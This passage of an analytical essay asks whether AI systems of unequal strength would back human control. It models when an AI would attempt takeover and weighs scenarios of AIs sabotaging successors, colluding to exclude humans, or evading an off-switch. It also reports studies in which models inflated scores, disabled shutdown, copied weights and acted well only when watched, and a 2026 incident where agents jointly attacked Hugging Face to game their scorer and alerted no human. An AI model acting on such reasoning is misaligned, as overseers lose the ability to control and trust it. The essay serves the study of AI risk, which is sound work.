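| 60% | Contest | Contest |

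The risk-neutral AI stops supporting human control when its chance of overtaking the others passes 10 per cent, and the cautious one when it passes about 32 per cent. Uncertainty can therefore give a strong AI a reason to support human control, but it can also make a weak one less willing to do so. If C were risk-neutral and certain to come last, it would side with the humans for a tenth of everything, but it would not if it thought it had a 15 per cent chance of overtaking the others.

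Philosophers dispute the assumption of equal chances even for imaginary choosers. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* criticises the philosopher Lara Buchak for relying on a version of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption, which the paper considers untenable. An AI's chances of being the strongest depend partly on facts it could learn, such as how much hardware each developer owns.

### How often the lead changes

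The lead among AI models has changed often. Epoch AI, a research institute, counted 17 changes of lead on its capability index between February 2024 and June 2026, or roughly seven a year. The median leader stayed in first place for about seven weeks. An AI whose plan took a year to carry out could not assume that it would still be ahead at the end.

However, these figures reflect the uncertainty facing developers more than the uncertainty facing individual AIs. A developer that falls behind can regain the lead with a new model, but the old model usually can't, because it improves little after training. A can therefore be fairly confident that it will lose first place and never get it back, unless its successor shares its goal.

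If A expects to fall behind, it has a reason to want human control to last, but it also has a reason to act before it loses its lead. Suppose A has a 40 per cent chance of taking over this month and almost no chance once a better model appears. In the four-AI example, even a cautious A would try, because 0.4 is above its threshold of 0.32. If the chance were 20 per cent, a cautious A would do better to accept the human order, but a risk-neutral A would still try. Frequent changes of lead are therefore reassuring only if the current leader is unlikely to succeed during its few weeks in the lead.

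These changes hardly matter for C. It runs an archive, and nobody is trying to make it the most capable system, so it can be almost certain that it will remain among the weakest whichever company is ahead.

Buchanan and Tullock recognise a similar limit to their theory. A dominant group with nothing to fear from the others would have no purely economic reason to agree to rules that gave everyone an equal say. Their argument also has little relevance to a society where groups are fixed and one clearly has the advantage. But they think even a very diverse society can agree on fair rules, as long as people can move between groups. AI developers do change places in this way, but a trained model mostly moves down the ranking.

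Buchanan and Tullock also assume that everyone must agree to the basic rules, which prevents anyone who can foresee the future from imposing rules that favour them. If human control ended, A would not need C's agreement to anything.

Even people who need each other's agreement may not be very uncertain about their future positions. A post on Econlib (2010) objects to Buchanan that most constitutional rules permanently lock in existing political advantages, and cites the United States Constitution as evidence. AIs could do the same. If A proposed a permanent halt to the development of new models, the halt would sound like a restraint on everyone but would also keep A in first place. C might still accept it, because it would at least stop A from getting further ahead.

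### The rival that nobody has built yet

The AI that A has most reason to fear may not exist yet. Vermeule (2001) points out that people who make decisions for the distant future may be unable to predict their descendants' characteristics. They can't favour their own descendants even if they want to, because they don't know who those descendants will be. A faces a similar problem, since it can't easily predict what its successors will want.

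Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would have good reason not to, because whatever it built could threaten it just as advanced AI threatens people. Salib imagines an AI that makes paperclips and builds a stronger system to collect steel for it. The new system starts to take apart the hardware the paperclip AI runs on, and the paperclip AI is too weak to stop it.

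Salib gives several reasons why giving the new system the same goal might not solve the problem. One is that identical goals can conflict if they refer to the system that has them. With such a goal, the paperclip AI might have to compete with its own copy for metal. Salib expects such goals to be common because developers usually reward a system for what it does, not for what others do.

An AI may also learn a different goal from the one its developers reward. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening locked chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key let the AI open more chests. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

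Likewise, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to care about bending metal into the right shape. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting paperclips was faster and come to care about casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original AI would regard it as a failure. The original could not copy its real goal into the successor unless it could first interpret its own workings.

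Even a small chance of failure adds up over successive versions. If each new version has a 90 per cent chance of keeping A's goal, the goal has only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten versions.

Salib thinks an AI is likely to understand the danger of self-improvement first, since most people can follow the argument. Improving on the best existing AI is harder, and making sure the improved system has the right goal is harder still. He therefore expects that an AI able to improve itself will usually know that doing so is dangerous but not how to do it safely. He predicts that progress will level off for a while once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide.

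METR found that AI help has made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, which gives no sign of such a pause. But this isn't strong evidence against Salib's argument, because the systems doing the work may have no long-term goals or no way to refuse.

### A pause without human control

If Salib is right, even the strongest AI has a reason to want someone to restrain its successors. In the discussion of *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, one commenter thinks poorly aligned future AIs endanger earlier AIs for the same reasons they endanger humanity. Another suggests that, besides refusing to help, early AIs could explain the danger to people and work towards an international treaty to slow development.

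Waiting may also be easier for AIs than for people. People who hope that advanced AI will cure their diseases may die during a long pause, but a developer can store an AI for decades at little cost. This advantage depends on developers keeping their old systems, including whatever those systems have learned while working.

However, fear of its successor might lead A to undermine human control rather than support it, because the people who could restrain the successor are also the ones who plan to build it. Salib suggests that a few capable AIs might work together to stop people from building successors by corrupting their data, adding errors to their code or damaging their hardware.

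A's behaviour may therefore depend on how people use their power. If they were racing to replace it, A would have little reason to help them stay in charge. If they instead limited how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as OpenAI has proposed, the limits would protect A too, and developers would have less reason to shut it down in favour of something better.

One commenter on the refusal proposal considers an AI that wants to be running in the distant future. Its developer will soon replace it, and it is too weak to prevent this. The AI might help stop the development of superintelligence and hope that grateful people will one day run it again. People are familiar to it, and some keep their promises, whereas an unknown superintelligence might see no point in rewarding a system that could no longer help it. But this would suit only an AI content to run under close supervision.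 C might not care about running again if its archive had disappeared in the meantime.

### Why an AI might help build its successor anyway

An AI may think that refusing would change nothing because another company's AI will do the work. Salib notes that this may be more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each side does best to hold back as long as the other does too.

Suppose A and B each expect a payoff of 0.3 if both refuse to build successors and 0.1 if both go ahead. If only one goes ahead, it gets 0.2 and the other gets nothing. A should refuse if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to refuse. If A had five rivals and any one of them could end the pause by going ahead, each would need to be about 87 per cent likely to refuse.

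Salib thinks AIs might manage this better than people. At first, only a few would be able to improve themselves, and they might be able to inspect one another's code. But humans could keep building new systems, and each one would make the agreement harder to maintain. If an AI refused to help, developers could also retrain it until it complied. Some commenters doubt this would work reliably, since an AI might recognise the training and cooperate only while it lasted.

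The danger may also be smaller than Salib believes. Another commenter thinks that an AI as good at research as the best humans would find it fairly easy to improve itself without changing its values too much. It could study its own program, choose what to learn next, and know that the method that produced it had worked at least once. Improving itself this way would be slower than building the most capable system possible, but the commenter guesses that a lead of a few months would be enough to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

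An AI with a simple goal may have a further advantage. People have never managed to write down everything they value, but B's only goal is to increase the total in one set of accounts. B could state that goal exactly and check whether its successor was pursuing it. Salib would reply that stating a goal doesn't make a system adopt it. The successor might also increase the total while B was watching and do something else once it was strong enough to ignore B.

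Other AIs may not mind what their successors want. A system that cares only about finishing today's task loses nothing if a later one takes over the world. Another might want AI to advance as fast as possible and be pleased to be overtaken. An AI that expected its developer to delete it soon might help a successor because it had little to lose, or because it bet that the successor would share its preferences.

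Training could also lead an AI to underestimate the danger. One commenter points out that developers select for systems that are productive at AI research, and that a system will probably be more productive if it believes its successors will be safe. Another replies that more capable AIs should find it easier to see whether the danger is real. If both are right, the systems most likely to underestimate the danger are those just capable enough to build a dangerous successor.

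### Agreements between superintelligences

In his 2018 essay "The Hour I First Believed", Scott Alexander considers whether a very strong AI might respect a weak one without any enforcement. He imagines superintelligences in separate universes, some far more powerful than others. They can't communicate, but each can predict the others well enough for them all to settle on the same agreement. Alexander suggests that the powerful might give weight to the goals of the weak, because they would all have agreed to this before knowing how powerful each would be.

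He draws on a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Someone who can predict your behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, they ask you for $100. If it lands heads, they give you $10,000, but only if they predicted you would have paid after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses you money, yet people who are willing to pay gain $4,950 on average.

The four AIs could benefit from a similar willingness. If each could trust the others to share everything equally after winning, each would be certain of a quarter. For the cautious AIs, this is worth √0.25, or 0.5, which is better than either the contest at 0.25 or human control at 0.32. For the risk-neutral AIs, it would be worth no more than the contest. So AIs that are uncertain of their rank don't always have reason to prefer human control, and cautious ones that could trust one another would have good reason to share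 among themselves and exclude humans.

That trust would be hard to justify. The strategy works only if the others can predict what the winner will do, and C probably cannot predict A. A may also have known its strength for as long as it has been able to reason about such agreements, which would put it in the position of someone who hears about the coin only after it has landed tails. Philosophers disagree about whether paying is rational in that case, so C could not count on A to decide that it was.

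### When the veil lifts

Agreements made under uncertainty become fragile once the parties learn their ranks. Suppose the four cautious AIs all agree to support human control, and A then discovers that it is strong enough to win. A would get a tenth of everything if it kept the agreement, but could gain the rest by breaking it.

The independent scholar Anthony de Jasay raised a similar objection to Buchanan and Rawls. According to *No Salvation through Constitutions* (2015), he argued that people have the same motives when they make constitutions as in ordinary politics. If that is true of AIs, A won't feel bound by an agreement just because it once had a good reason to make it.

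Humans could still hold A to the agreement if they were strong enough. Suppose A gets everything if it breaks the agreement successfully and nothing if people stop it. A risk-neutral A would keep its word only if people had more than a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. With square-root utility, about 68 per cent would be enough. If people were less reliable than this, the other AIs could expect the winner to break the agreement, so they would have little reason to value it.

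People would therefore gain most from help that the AIs could not undo later, given while they were still uncertain. An AI might reveal weaknesses in its developer's security or help to design a more reliable off-switch. If that AI later took the lead, it might regret having helped, but people would still know what it had told them.

Such requests might also help people learn what an AI expects. An AI that expects to lose gives up little by helping to build a reliable off-switch for whichever system turns out strongest, while one that expects to win gives up a great deal. If A kept finding reasons to delay the work, people might suspect that it already thought it knew which system would win. But A could foresee this suspicion, and might help willingly while leaving itself a way around the switch.

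## What present AI systems do when other AIs are at stake

Asking AIs to help build an off-switch is one way to learn what they expect, but an experiment could test the claim more directly. It would need two AI systems with different goals, one much more capable than the other, and an overseer that restrained both. The weaker system would choose whether to keep the overseer, and this choice would have to affect how well it achieved its goal.

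Suppose the two systems compete for 1,000 servers. While the overseer remains, the weaker system has 100 servers and a 50 per cent chance of losing them all, so it keeps 50 on average. If it helps remove the overseer, its average under the earlier contest formula with m = 2 is 200 servers against a rival twice as capable, 59 against one four times as capable and 10 against one ten times as capable. If it cares only about this average, it should keep the overseer when the rival is ten times as capable, but not in the other two cases.

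A system that was loyal to other AIs would help remove the overseer in all three cases, and one that simply obeyed its overseer would never do so. Experimenters would therefore have to vary the capability gap to distinguish self-interested calculation from loyalty or obedience. None of the experiments described below does this. They use participants of similar strength, or let a model with nothing to gain or lose decide another system's fate.

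### Agents that accepted a ruler

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) used language-model agents to test Hobbes's account of how people come to accept a sovereign. Nine agents each started with 2 units of food and 10 of land. Every day, an agent could farm or trade, or rob another agent. Each agent kept a record of the last 30 actions that involved it. The agents differed in aggressiveness, greed and strength, and strength affected who won a fight.

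At first, the agents robbed one another freely. Over time, they gave up some of their freedom in return for protection, and they eventually accepted one agent as an absolute sovereign and traded peacefully. This fits the idea that self-interested agents may want a common power over them. But the sovereign was one of the agents, so the nearest equivalent for C would be to accept A or B as its ruler, which would leave humans out.

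The researchers also deliberately kept the agents' strengths close together, because a very strong agent might have dominated the rest early on. They drew the strength scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so in a group of nine, the strongest agent would typically score about 1.0 and the weakest about 0.4. The experiment therefore comes close to the rough equality Hobbes assumed, and it can't show what agents would do about a rival as far ahead as A.

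The instructions may have produced much of the result. They described a need for survival and pleasure, and a desire for peace and stability that came from wanting long-term survival. An agent that followed this description closely might accept a ruler without working out whether it would be better off. The agents' training data probably also includes *Leviathan* and many summaries of it, so they may have been repeating its account.

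An agent's goal in this simulation came from its prompt and lasted only as long as the simulation. C would pursue its archive's growth in every task and would have reason to hide this from anyone testing it.

### Groups with and without sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice between a group that could enforce cooperation and one that could not. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined a group and decided how much to contribute to its common pool. The experimenters multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

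If all seven agents were in the same group, each got back about 0.23 tokens for every token it contributed, so an agent did best by contributing nothing and sharing what the others put in. In the group with sanctions, members could discourage this by spending tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from its target. With full cooperation, each agent could earn 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

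The results varied greatly between models, as this selection shows.

| Model | How often it chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They generally contributed less than the others, and o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69 per cent of cases. At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini chose the group with sanctions every time but contributed only about half its tokens.

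Models that chose the group with sanctions did not always do so to punish others. GPT-4o gave out rewards and almost no punishments, whereas people in an earlier version of the game punished more often than they rewarded. Some models may have joined for the rewards, or because a group with rules sounded more cooperative.

The agents began each round with the same number of tokens, and they punished one another without any outside authority. None was strong enough to take everything if the sanctions ended. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

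The difference between reasoning models and the others may matter more. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues associate failures of cooperation with reasoning aimed at the agent's own payoff. An agent has to spend tokens to punish others, so a self-interested agent would rather someone else did it. C might likewise leave it to other AIs to report A. If C were better at calculating, it could therefore be better at recognising that it needed human control but less willing to defend it.

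### Protecting another AI from shutdown

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested what eight models do when people intend to shut down another AI. They gave the models ordinary office tasks that affected the other AI's survival. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, which replicates part of the work, describes the scenarios. In one, the model had to mark 20 pieces of the other AI's work. A score below a threshold would lead to that AI's shutdown, and the experimenters made sure that an honest score would fall below it. In another, the model had to free up space on a server holding the other AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

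The model also learned how well it had worked with the other AI. A good partner had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral one 5.2 and a bad one 2.1.

All eight models sometimes protected the other AI. They raised its scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. Some also behaved properly only when they expected people to be watching. Rates of protection reached 99 per cent in some conditions and were higher for good partners, but models sometimes protected bad partners too. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting peers.

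These results support the common-obstacle argument less than they seem to. The models did resist human control for other AIs' sake, but they had no reason to fear the AIs they protected. A low trust score meant that the other AI had been an unhelpful colleague, and nothing suggested that it would take the model's resources if it survived. The other AI was also failing at its work, so it is a poor substitute for A.

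The replication tested whether the models were favouring AIs in particular. It replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the history of the relationship the same. Across four models, it found no significant difference between protecting the AI and protecting the person. A small difference could still exist, but the models do not seem to have been siding with AIs against humans.

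Duke University's *I'm Sorry HAL, I Can't Say That* (2026) suggests two explanations that fit this result. Models may learn loyalty from the human writing they train on, or they may extend a rule against causing harm to cover deleting an AI. Some Claude models openly refused the tasks because they considered the shutdown unethical, which fits the second explanation. Under either explanation, the model would not be calculating how the other AI's survival affected its own goals.

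More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to protect the other AI, but it made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less likely to do so. The models were not simply misunderstanding their instructions. In 99 per cent of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning mentioned the conflict with its task and gave a justification. However, such reasoning may not reveal what caused the behaviour.

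The replication also compared five sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, from 2 billion to 397 billion weights. Smaller models tended to protect the other AI more, though the rate did not fall with every increase in size. This is limited evidence against the claim that weaker AIs would support human control, because only the size of the protecting model changed and a small model had no stronger rival to fear. The replication suggests that small models may protect more because they apply their safety training less reliably or are less likely to notice that they are in a test.

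The exact rates are uncertain. The replication's rates were within 10 percentage points of the original's for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but differed by more than 20 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Potter's team also got different results than they had published when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up. The developer may have changed the model in the meantime.

An honest low score in these tests is similar to a report by C that leads people to shut A down, except that C would gain something from the shutdown, while the models in the tests gained nothing from the other AI's removal. The tests still give developers a reason for caution, because a developer that uses one model to check another cannot assume that the two will behave as rivals.

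### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Much larger numbers of AI agents acted together in July 2026, in the attack on Hugging Face that preceded OpenAI's training pauses. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

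Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they were looking for a way to fool the system that scored them. METR used AI to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined when participation was rising fastest. The analysis classified 97 as hoping to learn about the scoring system or gain access to it, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have more than one motive.

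Of the 1,200 agents, only 700 joined, but the rest did not necessarily refuse, because the agents started and stopped at different times. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. METR describes only one agent that decided not to take part at all, because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but otherwise continued.

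Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, but METR found none that alerted a human. It searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting one. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, or saw no easy way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board and treated the other agents as the authority. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for such searches, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack. It warns that it may have missed errors or deception in the analysis.

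The incident shows that AI agents can unite against human restrictions quickly and without anyone asking them to. It is much weaker evidence that rival AIs would do so. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of a single OpenAI research model. They had the same training and similar tasks, and a discovery by one could help all the others. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, so two models did work together, but both came from OpenAI and neither had a reason to fear the other.

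Training may also explain some of the cooperation. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to work with other agents in certain situations. The agents may also have treated messages on the board as instructions. When asked to risk its own task, one agent reasoned that it should "obey collective". C would not have a habit of obeying A unless its training had produced one.

Several agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, with no benefit to themselves, so that others could learn from the results. Coordinating agents often looked for volunteers with little computing time left and sometimes pressed those who hesitated. Some volunteers had little to lose because they believed they could no longer pass. Another agent abandoned a risky plan because it estimated that the danger to its own task outweighed the likely benefit to the group. Both concern for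 others and concern for their own results could therefore affect what the agents did.

The agents developed some rules without humans. They assigned owners to shared work, and an agent could call for a hold or veto another's plan. One agent dropped the idea of emailing a real person after another objected. When impersonation became a problem, at least 19 agents published keys that let others check who had written a message. But some agents ignored holds, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal.

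Nothing forced the agents to obey these rules. The rules may have worked as well as they did because most of the agents wanted the same thing and could all have it. If one learned how to fool the scoring system, the others could use the same method. C and A, by contrast, compete for the same servers.

The agents' failure to report the attack is also weak evidence of what C would do, because they had no obvious way to report it and no reason to expect anything in return. A developer could test this by giving agents a reporting channel and offering them something they wanted in exchange for using it. It could then compare how often they reported copies of themselves with how often they reported a stronger model that threatened their goals.
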